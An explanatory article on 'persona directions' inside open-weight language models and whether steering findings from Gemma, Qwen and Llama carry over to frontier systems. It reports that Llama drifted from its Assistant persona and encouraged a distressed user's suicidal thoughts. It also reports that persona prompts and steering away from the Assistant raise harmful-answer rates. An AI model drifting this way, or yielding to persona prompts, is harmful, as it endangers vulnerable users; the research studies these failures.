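# Generalizing persona findings from small open-weight models to frontier AI systems

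## Persona directions and the models they were found in

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude can write in the voice of almost any character, such as a pirate, a tax lawyer or a swarm of insects. Researchers who study how these models work internally call such a character a persona. They have found that they can identify the persona a model is playing from its internal state, and that changing this state can change the persona. Most of the evidence comes from models that anyone can download, with roughly 3 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The most capable models, called frontier systems, mostly run on their developers' own servers, where outsiders cannot examine their internal states. The question is how much of what researchers learned from the downloadable models also holds for frontier systems.

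*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026) mapped the personas of three models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The last number in each name is the parameter count in billions. None of the three was a frontier model when the study came out.

### The Assistant as one character among many

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they train a network on a very large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. To continue a ghost story well, it has to predict what the ghost would say, and to continue a court transcript, it has to predict what the witness would say. A base model can therefore write as many different characters, and it has no obvious character of its own. It also does not reliably answer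 questions, so when Lu and colleagues wanted to know how base models describe themselves, they supplied openings such as "My job is to" and collected the continuations.

In the second stage, post-training, developers train the base model further on example conversations, human judgements of its replies and sometimes a written set of principles. The result is an instruct model, which by default answers as a helpful, honest and harmless Assistant. Lu and colleagues treat this Assistant as one more character, which the model has become very good at predicting. The model can still produce other characters, and will usually answer as a bard if a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) asks for one.

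This picture is an interpretation, but it has some support. Given the same texts, Gemma's base model varied between characters along nearly the same main dimensions as its instruct model. If post-training teaches a default character and leaves the alternatives in place, a conversation might unintentionally move the model away from the default. In one exchange that Lu and colleagues staged, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from its Assistant character while talking to a simulated user in distress, and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts.

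### Activations, directions and steering

Phrases like "moved away from its Assistant character" have a literal, numerical meaning here. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Qwen 3 32B has 64 layers and Llama 3.3 70B has 80. For each token, the model keeps a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer computes an update from this list and adds it back in. Researchers call the list the residual stream and its values at a given token and layer an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

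An activation is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Subtracting one point from another gives an arrow, and a direction is the way that arrow points, regardless of length. To find a persona's direction, researchers have the model answer the same questions twice, once as its default Assistant and once as, say, a pirate. They average the activations over each set of answers and subtract one average from the other. Whatever the two sets share, such as topic or English grammar, should mostly cancel. What remains reflects the consistent differences between the two voices.

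Suppose a model kept only two numbers per token, and its Assistant answers averaged (3, 1) while its pirate answers averaged (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so only the first number tracks the persona. In a real model the arithmetic is the same, but the difference is spread over thousands of numbers, and any one of them need not mean anything by itself. If *v* is the direction, scaled to length one, and *h* is a new activation, then the projection ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. It measures how far the activation lies along the direction at that token. The Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues is a direction of this kind, running from the average of many characters, drawn from a list of 275 roles, to the default Assistant.

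A direction that separates two personas might play no part in producing them. For example, a direction that separates a pirate persona from another might only track nautical vocabulary, which accompanies the pirate persona but does not cause it. Researchers usually test whether a direction has a causal role by steering. While the model generates text, they replace each activation *h* at a chosen layer with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction and α sets the strength and sign of the steering, and check whether the text changes as expected.

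Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B that it was an economist and asked where it came from. Without steering, it replied that it was a language model developed at Alibaba. When pushed away from the Assistant end of the axis, it said it had been born in São Paulo. A harder push produced something closer to a sermon. The strength of the push matters a great deal, since a large enough one degrades the text. They therefore set α relative to the average length of the activations at the layer being steered, because a push of the same absolute size may strongly affect one model and barely affect another.

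### Why researchers need the weights

Reading and steering both happen in the middle of the model's computation. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights (its parameters) can run it on their own hardware, stop at layer 32, copy the activation, add a vector and let the computation continue. A customer of a closed model instead sends text to the developer's server through an API, an interface for other people's programs, and receives text back, sometimes with probabilities for the most likely tokens. The server computes activations to produce the reply, but an ordinary API does not return them or accept a vector to add. According to its announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a flagship model released in September 2026, is available through ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and two cloud platforms. Outside researchers can study its personas only through what those services return.

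Lu and colleagues divide their models the same way. They used stronger models, which they call frontier models, for tasks that required only text. Claude Sonnet 4 helped write the list of characters, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 took turns playing the human user in long conversations. Every activation in the study comes from Gemma, Qwen and Llama, which they call their target models, or from closely related models.

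A tester can find out from text alone whether a closed model drops its Assistant manner after forty messages about consciousness. But because two models could show the same lapse for different internal reasons, the tester would need access to the activations to find out whether they moved in a particular direction as the manner changed, and whether pushing them back would have prevented the change.

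### How far the studied models are from the frontier

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines benchmark results into a single scale of general capability. A score is informative mainly when compared with other scores. The table below uses scores and release dates that Epoch AI published in 2026, with the scores computed from more than 50 benchmarks.

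| Model | Developer | Weights | Released | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Google DeepMind | open | 24 June 2024 | 122.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | open | 6 December 2024 | 127.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Alibaba | open | 29 April 2025 | no score |
| GPT-4o (first version) | OpenAI | closed | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | closed | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | closed | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 |
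| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | open | 16 June 2026 | 152.7 |

In January 2026 the highest-scoring model was GPT-5.2 Pro, 27 points above Llama 3.3 70B and 32 above Gemma 2 27B. By April GPT-5.5 Pro led them by 34 and 39 points. GPT-6 Astra scores about 167, nearly 40 points above Llama and 45 above Gemma. It is no longer OpenAI's newest model; the *GPT-6 Astra* page from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models, lists a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the gap between the frontier and the model a finding came from grows by a little over a point a month.

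Llama 3.3 70B scores 34 points below GPT-5.5 Pro on the index, about twice the 17-point gap between GPT-4 (March 2023) and o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model (December 2024). Falcon-7B, a small model from April 2023, scores 34 points below Llama 3.3 70B, and few people would expect a detailed finding about Falcon-7B to carry over to Llama 3.3 70B without a check. These comparisons assume that a point means roughly the same thing all along the scale, which is debatable. Llama 3.3 70B scores about the same as GPT-4 Turbo did in April 2024, when that model led the index.

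Qwen 3 32B's capability is harder to estimate. The much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, released the same day, scores 139.6, and Qwen 3 32B presumably falls somewhat below that. Qwen 3 32B may well be the most capable of the three models. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 7.1 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, close to the figure for Llama 3.3 70B and more than three times the figure for Gemma 2 27B. A speculative estimate for GPT-5 is about nine times Qwen 3 32B's figure.

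GPT-4o is no longer a frontier system, although it was a commercial laboratory's flagship, has closed weights, and powered ChatGPT from mid-2024 into 2025. It scores barely a point above Llama 3.3 70B, a difference well within the uncertainty of both estimates. A measurement inside GPT-4o can therefore show that a pattern survives in a laboratory's production model, but it is weak evidence about systems some 40 points higher on the scale.

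Closed weights and model size each explain only part of the gap between the studied models and current ones. GLM-5.2 has open weights and scores 25 points higher than Llama 3.3 70B, so outsiders could in principle study a model much closer to the frontier. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April that two newer open models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, had reached the general level of GPT-5 with about as many parameters as the older Qwen and Gemma models, although they scored far lower on a test of factual knowledge and hallucination (−42 and −45, against −10 for GPT-5). Much of the gap therefore comes from newer data and training methods. Extrapolating from Gemma 2 27B to a frontier system means assuming that persona findings hold across changes in training and also across changes in scale, and either assumption could be wrong even if the other is right.

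The index measures capability, not personas, so a persona pattern might be the same in models that score 122 and 167, or differ between two models with equal scores. The gap in scores shows how far a finding must be extrapolated.

### Four meanings of "it generalizes"

Someone who says that a persona finding generalizes to frontier systems could mean any of four things:

- Existence: the pattern appears in another model at all. For example, the default Assistant in a new model also sits near one end of the main direction along which characters differ.
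- Structure: the pattern has the same shape. For example, bards and tricksters cluster at one end of that direction in the new model, and reviewers and consultants at the other.
- Effect: intervening on the pattern does the same thing. For example, a push away from the Assistant end makes the new model, too, claim a human birthplace.
- Settings: the same numbers work. For example, an intervention tuned for layers 56 to 71 of Llama 3.3 70B works at those layers of the new model.

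Persona directions differ even among the three models Lu and colleagues studied. All three have an Assistant Axis, but Gemma's third main direction of persona variation has almost nothing in common with the third direction in Qwen or Llama. When steered away from the Assistant, Qwen tended to describe a human life story as its own, while Gemma more often adopted nonhuman identities. The best layers for stabilising the Assistant in Qwen were 46 to 53, and these layer numbers could not simply be reused in Llama, which has a different number of layers.

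Subtracting one average from another yields a direction in any model, so computing an "Assistant Axis" for a new system would by itself prove very little about whether the axis exists there. Showing that it exists requires a test the direction could fail, such as whether it lines up with the main way characters differ or predicts behaviour in new conversations. Lu and colleagues recommend that anyone repeating the work compute the axis by subtraction, because the leading direction of variation in another model may be something other than the Assistant Axis.

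How much it matters that part of a finding fails to transfer depends on what the finding is used for. A laboratory that wants to keep its own model in character needs the steering effect but can search for its own settings, so it loses little if Llama's layer numbers do not transfer. The argument that all large models learn much the same set of characters from human writing requires the structure to match across models, and a successful steering experiment would not be enough to show that.

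## How persona directions are extracted and compared between models

A persona direction is the difference between two averages of a model's activations, each taken over many answers the model gave when following instructions. Whether two models appear to share a direction depends partly on how researchers collected and filtered those answers and on what they compared.

### From prompts to vectors

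For each of their 275 roles, Lu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write five system prompts telling the model to play that role. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, and used the same questions for every role so that topics would cancel in the subtraction. One question asks how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which an acerbic character would presumably answer less kindly than a diplomatic one. The model answered every question under each of the five prompts, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. For the default Assistant, it answered the list five more times, once with no system prompt and four times with a bland one such as "Respond as yourself".

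Models do not always adopt the role they are given, so a judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, graded every answer from 0 (the model refuses) to 3 (it plays the role fully), with 2 meaning that the model still called itself an AI but took on some of the role's attributes. Lu and colleagues discarded the 0s and 1s and treated the 2s and 3s as separate characters, so one model can have both a "somewhat robot" and a "fully robot" vector. They required at least ten usable answers for each vector. Out of 550 possible vectors, this left 463 for Qwen 3 32B, 448 for Gemma 2 27B and 377 for Llama 3.3 70B. A vector computed from a dozen answers is much noisier than one computed from a thousand, but each counts as one role in the later analysis.

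For the remaining answers, the researchers record the activations at a middle layer and average them over the response tokens to get the role vector. The average excludes the system prompt's tokens, although they influence the activations being averaged.

Studies of traits, such as sycophancy, mostly follow a similar pipeline that Runjin Chen and colleagues published in 2025. It uses pairs of system prompts, one that encourages the trait and one that discourages it. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, write the final subtraction as

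*v* = (1/|D⁺|) Σ *h*(*x*) − (1/|D⁻|) Σ *h*(*x*)

where the first sum runs over D⁺, the answers that express the trait, and the second over D⁻, the answers that do not. |D⁺| and |D⁻| are the numbers of answers in each set, and *h*(*x*) is the activation at one layer averaged over the tokens of answer *x*. Averaging within each answer first means that a long answer counts no more than a short one. If a model refuses to produce any positive examples, as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b did for "evil", D⁺ is empty and there is no vector.

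The Assistant Axis has the same form, and only the fully role-playing vectors count towards the average of the characters.

### Finding the main directions without choosing a contrast

Unlike the subtraction, principal component analysis (PCA) doesn't require choosing two sets to contrast in advance. Given role vectors *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, it first subtracts their mean *r̄* from each. It then finds the unit vector *u* that maximises the sum of ⟨*r*ᵢ − *r̄*, *u*⟩² over all roles. This is the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the roles are most spread out. Each later component maximises the same sum among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

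Lu and colleagues call the space spanned by the first few components "persona space". It took 4 components to explain 70% of the variance between role vectors in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Persona space explained 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in the models' activations on ordinary chat answers. The rest probably reflects the answers' topics and sentence structure.

The directions PCA finds depend on the list of roles as well as on the model. If the list contained only fifty kinds of accountant, the main direction might separate auditors from bookkeepers.

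### Why two models' directions cannot be compared number by number

Within one model, researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity. They multiply the directions entry by entry, add up the products and divide by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In a space of several thousand dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine close to 0.

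The cosine between directions from two different models often cannot be computed, because the models keep different numbers of values per token. Llama 3.1 8B keeps 4,096, for example, and Qwen2.5 3B keeps 2,048. Even if the widths matched, the cosine would still be a poor measure of similarity, because two models can store the same information in different positions. In the two-number example of the previous section, the direction separating the Assistant from the pirate was (2, 0). A model that stored the same information with the two numbers swapped would have the direction (0, 2). The cosine between these two directions is 0, although the models behave identically.

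Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) show in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that a model's internal directions can change without changing its output. If we replace every activation *h* at some layer with *Ah*, where *A* is any invertible matrix, and replace the next layer's weights *W* with *WA*⁻¹, the next layer still computes *WA*⁻¹*Ah* = *Wh*, so the output stays the same. But a direction *v* becomes *Av*, which may point somewhere else. In real transformers, normalisation steps restrict which matrices work exactly. There is little reason to expect two separately trained models to end up with the same arrangement of directions.

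Unlike unrelated models, a base model and the instruct model made from it can be compared directly, because the instruct model starts from the base model's weights. Lu and colleagues compared Gemma's base and instruct versions this way and found cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 between their respective first three components.

### Comparing the order of the roles

To compare unrelated models, Lu and colleagues use role loadings, which do not depend on model width. A role loading is the cosine between a role vector and a principal component, so each role has one number. For two models that played the same roles, the correlation between their lists of loadings measures how similarly they arrange the roles.

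Suppose Model A represents each token with two numbers, Model B uses three, and both have played five roles. The table shows the role vectors with the mean subtracted.

| Role | Vector in A | Loading in A | Vector in B | Loading in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | (5, 0) | 1 | (3, 0, 4) | 0.8 |
| Consultant | (4, −3) | 0.8 | (0, 0, 5) | 1 |
| Teacher | (0, 6) | 0 | (−6, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Bard | (−4, −3) | −0.8 | (0, 0, −5) | −1 |
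| Ghost | (−5, 0) | −1 | (3, 0, −4) | −0.8 |

In Model A, the squares of the first numbers add up to 25 + 16 + 0 + 16 + 25 = 82, and the squares of the second numbers add up to 0 + 9 + 36 + 9 + 0 = 54. The products of the first and second numbers add up to −12 + 12 = 0, so no slanted direction has a larger spread than the first number alone, and PC1 is (1, 0). The same calculation for Model B gives 54 for the first number, 0 for the second and 82 for the third, so PC1 is (0, 0, 1).

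The consultant's loading in Model A is then (4 × 1 + (−3) × 0) / √(4² + 3²) = 4/5 = 0.8, and the other loadings follow in the same way. Both lists of loadings have a mean of zero, so their correlation is the sum of the products divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares:

(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 + 1 × 0.8) / √(3.28 × 3.28) = 3.2 / 3.28 ≈ 0.98

If PCA had returned (0, 0, −1) for Model B, the result would have been −0.98. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so researchers have to match the signs before comparing models.

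The 0.98 correlation shows that both models place the reviewer and consultant towards one end and the bard and ghost towards the other. But the two models order the roles within each pair differently. Model A has the reviewer at the extreme end where Model B has the consultant, and the bard and ghost also trade places. Real comparisons use hundreds of roles, and Lu and colleagues report correlations above 0.92 for PC1, which chance would not produce. Still, if a role list consists largely of sensible professionals and fantastical creatures, much of a high correlation could come from both models separating these two groups.

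The comparison also doesn't show what effect steering would have or how strong it should be, because it involves no steering. The correlation would still be 0.98 even if the later layers of Model B ignored its third number. If every vector in Model B were ten times as long, all the loadings would stay the same, but a push that used to be large would now be small relative to the vectors.

Swapping or rotating a model's numbers leaves every loading unchanged, but stretching one of them changes the loadings. Doubling the first number throughout Model B raises that number's sum of squares from 54 to 216. PC1 then becomes the direction that separates the teacher from the reviewer and the ghost, and it no longer matches Model A. Yet a compensating change in the next layer could keep Model B's output the same. So when a component differs between two models, part of the difference may come from the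 scale of their stored numbers.

### Agreement that comes from the shared inputs

Lu and colleagues gave all three models the same role prompts and questions, and used the same judge to filter the answers. This shared setup could explain some of the agreement between the models. Almost any competent model will produce flowery language when prompted to play a bard and something like a report when prompted to play a reviewer. If every model simply represents whether it is producing flowery language or a report, PC1 might separate the same roles in all of them without capturing much about character.

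Lu and colleagues conclude from the close match between Gemma's base and instruct versions that the main directions of persona variation probably come from pre-training. The match fits just as well with directions that describe the text being processed, because the base model was only processing answers that the instruct model had written. Both explanations may be partly right.

If shared inputs forced models to agree, the models would presumably agree on every component, so the mismatch in Gemma's third component is evidence against this explanation. The inputs might still account for much of the agreement on the first component.

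The choice of individual roles has little effect on the Assistant Axis. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B from only 30 roles and 50 questions, and their version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one. But they drew both the roles and the questions at random from the original lists, which preserves the original mixture of professionals and mystics. A harder test would use a list that someone else wrote with a different mixture of roles. Another would feed the same answers to an unrelated text-embedding model. If the roles fell in the same order in that model, the order would probably reflect the text of the answers.

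### How well one model agrees with itself

Directions from two models are unlikely to match more closely than directions from repeated extractions in one model. Yoo and colleagues ran their extraction twice in Qwen 3 32B, and the two axes had a cosine of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. If the errors in different runs are independent, the measured cosine between two directions is the true cosine multiplied by √(*c*₁*c*₂), where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the cosines between each direction and its own repeat. Even if the English and Swahili axes were identical, their measured cosine would therefore be √(0.969 × 0.886) ≈ 0.93.

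Similar reasoning applies to role loadings. If each model's loadings correlated at 0.92 between two runs, 0.92 would be the highest correlation we could expect between two such models. But the axis averages over many roles, so it should be much more consistent between runs than a single role's loading, which is based on a dozen answers. The repeat figures for the axis therefore don't show how much of the gap between 0.92 and 1 is noise.

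Changing the extraction method alters the axis more than repeating the same method does. When Yoo and colleagues instead used the trait pipeline to contrast the Assistant with just five roles from the far end of the axis, the cosine with the published axis fell to 0.831. This corresponds to an angle of about 34 degrees, compared with about 14 degrees between the two English runs.

### Sensitivity to prompts and judges

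For traits, the style of the prompts can matter even more. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares vectors extracted from description, dialogue and narration in two open models, OLMo-3 and Apertus. Vectors for the same trait from different styles had cosines below 0.5. On Apertus-8B, the dialogue vectors had a mean steering effect of 18.6 on dialogue prompts and 5.3 on narration prompts, although the spread across prompts was larger than either mean. If one group extracts vectors from dialogue in Llama and another from narration in Qwen, the difference in prompt style alone might explain a mismatch between their findings.

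Smaller changes in wording seem to do less harm, at least to steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors from several training prompt types steered about equally well, but the size and reliability of the effect varied widely across datasets.

The prompts usually come from another language model, and Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested in *PERSONA* how much the choice of that model matters. They extracted personality vectors from LLaMA-3-8B using prompts from four models, then scored the steered model on a personality benchmark. The score is the sum of the ratings for two opposite trait poles, each from 1 to 5, so the maximum is 10. It was 9.60 with prompts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 9.28, 9.05 and 8.93 with prompts from three Qwen2.5 models, ordered from largest to smallest.

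Feng and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness, and even the smallest writer did well. But instructing the model to show the trait, without steering, scored 8.39. Steering with Claude's prompts scored 1.21 points higher, and switching to the weakest writer removed 0.67 points of that gain, more than half. The check also compares only scores, so it doesn't show whether the four sets of vectors pointed the same way.

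Judges filter answers before the averaging and score the text that a steered model produces. Most of the validation concerns the scoring, on which judges agree closely. When Feng and colleagues steered a model strongly towards inventiveness, judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave it 96.1, 95.5 and 96.8 out of 100. On a sample of 200 answers, GPT-4.1-mini's ratings correlated at 0.91 on average with those of three human experts. Zeng and colleagues swapped GPT-4.1-mini for gpt-oss-20b on three traits and got similar curves.

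The filter matters more for the direction itself, since it determines which answers go into the average. When Yoo and colleagues reran their analysis without filtering, the differences between languages kept the same pattern. This is reassuring about the judge, but it compares languages within a model. A filter could still affect two models differently if one breaks character more often.

### Whether a steering vector is the only one that works

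Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that steering a model with a vector cannot show how the model represents a trait such as formality, because many different vectors would have worked equally well. If they are right, researchers who make two models more formal by adding a vector extracted from each cannot conclude that both models represent formality in the same way.

The proof treats the model as approximately linear for small changes to its activations. Adding α*v* at some layer changes the next-token scores by about α*Jv*, where the matrix *J* records how each score responds to each number in the activation. If a nonzero vector *v*₀ satisfies *Jv*₀ = 0, then *J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv*, so adding *v* + *v*₀ has the same effect as adding *v*. The same is true for any multiple of *v*₀, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as *v*.

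The argument requires a *v*₀ that has no effect for any prompt, even though *J* changes from prompt to prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that such directions are plentiful. Across 200 prompts, the activations of Llama 3.1 8B varied substantially along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But if each prompt supplied one activation, 200 prompts could not have covered more than 200 dimensions in any model. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that pushing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary may still affect the output.

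Researchers added random perpendicular vectors to the steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. The trait scores barely moved, with average differences of 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. This is less surprising given that the original vector was still part of the sum. The added vectors did affect the models' output, though. In Qwen, steering for formality shifted the next-token scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length shifted them by a further 40.9. The text was probably changing in ways that a formality classifier does not measure.

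One comparison extracted vectors from the same activations using two methods, the usual difference of means and the first principal component. The cosines between the resulting vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects on the trait scores differed by no more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the most extreme case, sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions but had similar effects. This could mean that both vectors worked or that neither had much effect.

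*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that ready-made persona vectors, such as one for a skeptic, reduce sycophancy in Gemma and Qwen models about as well as a vector built specifically for that purpose. The persona vectors were nearly perpendicular to the targeted vector (absolute cosines below 0.17), and the signs of the cosines differed between the two models.

The proof may overstate how freely one can vary a steering vector, but quite different vectors do seem able to produce much the same behaviour. Success at steering two models is therefore poor evidence that they share a structure, and a vector's failure in a new model does not show that the model lacks the trait. The difference of means is still not arbitrary, since a given set of answers has only one. The role-loading comparison is not affected because it involves no steering.

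## The Assistant Axis in Gemma, Qwen and Llama

Google, Alibaba and Meta trained Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B separately, so a pattern found in all three is unlikely to be an accident of one company's training. Lu and colleagues gave each model the same roles and questions and compared the resulting persona spaces through their role loadings. The main direction along which characters differ is very similar across the three models, and the second and third directions are progressively less similar.

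### Agreement falls with each component

The table shows how strongly the models' loadings correlate. The first three rows come from the roles, and the last three come from a second run in which Lu and colleagues replaced the roles with 240 traits such as "calm" and "flippant".

| Component | Qwen with Llama | Gemma with the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Roles, first | above 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| Roles, second | 0.89 | below 0.61 |
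| Roles, third | 0.56 | close to 0 |
| Traits, first | above 0.81 | 0.93 with Qwen, above 0.81 with Llama |
| Traits, second | 0.86 | above 0.70 |
| Traits, third | 0.91 | above 0.72 |

In all three models, the first role component has performers, wanderers and supernatural beings at one end and analytical professionals at the other. The second component matches well between Qwen and Llama, where it runs from collective minds, such as a swarm or a hive, to fallible individuals, such as a teenager or a procrastinator. Gemma's instead separates chefs, bartenders and podcasters from theorists and summarizers.

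By the third component, even Qwen and Llama agree only moderately. In Qwen, this component separates caregivers from hackers and spies; in Llama, idealists and evangelists from robots and mathematicians; and in Gemma, solitary scholars from teachers and tutors. Lu and colleagues based these interpretations on the roles at each end, and they put question marks after their labels for the third component.

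Some of the disagreement may come from the order of the components, because these correlations compare the second component with the second and the third with the third. If the data has a similar spread along two directions, a small difference between models can swap the order of those directions, and a direction that both models have would then look like a mismatch.

An appendix table gives weak evidence of such a swap. It lists purist and avatar at one end of Gemma's third component, and procrastinator and fool at the other. All four also appear at the corresponding ends of the second component in Qwen or Llama. The evidence is weak partly because the paper's tables conflict. The appendix lists the Gemma roles from the main comparison under Gemma's base model, and gives a different list for the instruct model. One of the two tables is probably mislabelled.

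The models agree more consistently on traits than on roles. The correlations for the first three trait components are all at least 0.70, and Gemma's third trait component resembles those of the other models, unlike its third role component. So Gemma's mismatch seems to depend on what researchers ask the models to act out, or on how they compute the vectors. They compute a trait vector by subtracting answers that suppress the trait, which they can't do for a role because it has no opposite.

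The comparison also leaves out more of the variation among roles in Llama than in Gemma or Qwen. Llama's roles vary along many more directions, so much of the difference between its characters lies beyond the first three components.

### Where the Assistant sits

Lu and colleagues ran PCA on the role vectors alone, then placed the default Assistant in the resulting space, where it could have landed anywhere. With each component scaled from 0 to 1 between its two most extreme roles, the Assistant lay 0.03 from the edge of the first component and 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearer edge of the next nine. This is better evidence for a shared Assistant direction than subtraction alone could provide.

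The test was not completely independent of the Assistant, though, because the role vectors include those from "somewhat role-playing" answers, in which the model still calls itself an AI. If many of these vectors lie near the default Assistant, they would help make distance from the Assistant the largest source of variation.

Lu and colleagues computed the Assistant Axis by subtraction. Its cosine similarity with the first component is above 0.71 at each model's middle layer and above 0.60 at every layer. A cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The correlation of 0.92 between models is for the first component, which is related to the axis but may differ from it considerably. Lu and colleagues warn that the first component may not be an Assistant Axis at all in another model.

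The default Assistant also has a slightly different character in each model. "Generalist" is among the five roles closest to it in all three. But its closest traits include calm and methodical in Gemma, pensive and educational in Qwen, and strategic and patient in Llama. The roles furthest from it include fool, zealot and narcissist in both Gemma and Llama, and pirate, comedian and leviathan in Qwen.

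### What replaces the Assistant under steering

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles near its Assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger. An unsteered model typically takes on such a role while still calling itself an AI. They wrote four system prompts for each role and asked five questions, such as "What is your name?". They steered each model along the axis at a middle layer and had another model, DeepSeek-V3, classify who seemed to be speaking.

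Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to speak as someone else, but the personas they adopted differed by model family. Qwen most often claimed to be human. In the role of a nutritionist, it introduced itself as Dr. Elara Quinn and claimed more than a decade of experience. Gemma rarely claimed to be human. In the role of a judge, it called itself "Judge LawBot", an AI, before steering. After steering, it spoke as Judgement itself and said it was forged in the fires of the "Legal Forge".

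Llama was the most likely to abandon the Assistant persona, and the personas it adopted instead were split evenly between human and nonhuman. It showed some of this tendency before any steering. In the role of a planner, unsteered Llama gave its name as Ethan Thompson. After steering, the planner's name was Ka'zion, and it had come from "the whispers of the cosmos".

Stronger steering brings out a mystical, theatrical voice in Gemma and Llama. Qwen also moves towards this voice under the strongest steering, but still often invents human biographies.

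The far end of the axis is the average of all the roles a model fully played, so steering a model away from the Assistant does not target any particular character. Lu and colleagues suggest that this average corresponds to different behaviour in each model. The average may also include different roles in each model, because fewer role vectors passed the filter in Llama than in Gemma or Qwen.

Steering towards the Assistant had a more uniform effect. Lu and colleagues sampled 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a prompt that assigns a persona likely to answer it. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Steering towards the Assistant substantially reduced the rate of harmful answers. In most cases the model still engaged with the question but answered harmlessly, and refusals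 rose only slightly in some models. Steering away from the Assistant raised the rate of harmful answers a little, until the text began to degrade.

It is harder to predict what a new model will become when it stops being the Assistant, because Gemma, Qwen and Llama each become something different.

### How much of the axis comes from pre-training

If the axis comes from pre-training, it should be more likely to appear in any model that learned from similar human writing, whereas an axis that comes from post-training might depend on each developer's methods. Lu and colleagues ran two tests that provide evidence about where the axis comes from.

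Vectors for the same role in Gemma's base and instruct versions had a cosine similarity above 0.99. The base model only processed the instruct model's answers, so this match does not show that it would produce the same range of characters on its own.

The 0.99 figure may also overstate the similarity. Activations at a given layer often share a large component regardless of the text, which raises the cosine between any two averages unless researchers subtract that component first.

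In the second test, Lu and colleagues extracted axes from the instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used them to steer the corresponding base models. The base models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times per opening at each steering strength. Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised and labelled the completions.

Steering towards the Assistant made both base models more likely to describe supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less likely to describe a spiritual or religious purpose. It also made them describe themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Energetic and anxious traits became less common in Gemma's self-descriptions, while creative and curious traits became less common in Llama's.

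This is stronger evidence than the first test provided, because the base models composed the text, but the direction still came from the instruct models. The experiment shows that a direction found in the instruct models has a related effect in the base models. It does not show whether this is the main direction along which a base model's own characters differ. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mostly builds on helpful human characters from pre-training and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training. Neither test included Qwen.

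### One model with 31 axes

All of these comparisons used English. Yoo and colleagues extracted a separate Assistant Axis from Qwen 3 32B in each of 31 languages, using GPT-5.6 Sol to translate the prompts and questions. Because the axes all come from one model, the researchers could compare them directly using cosine similarity.

Across the 30 other languages, the cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. Noise between repeated extractions explains only a little of the difference between the axes, since identical English and Swahili axes would still have had a measured cosine of about 0.93. Dividing 0.378 by 0.93 to correct for this noise gives an estimated true cosine of about 0.41, or an angle of 66 degrees.

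The axes differ most from English in languages with little text online. Yoo and colleagues measured the amount of text by each language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The mean cosine was 0.846 for languages with more than 1% of pages, 0.777 for those with 0.1% to 1%, and 0.577 for those with less.

In languages with more text, the axis was also longer, meaning the default Assistant and the role-played characters were further apart. The default Assistant in these languages also lay closer to the Assistant end of the English axis. Yoo and colleagues found all three relationships in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B too, with the correlations given below.

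| Correlation with a language's share of web pages | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the English axis | 0.774 | 0.834 | 0.482 |
| Length of the axis | 0.904 | 0.835 | 0.529 |
| Default Assistant's position on the English axis | 0.831 | 0.862 | 0.657 |

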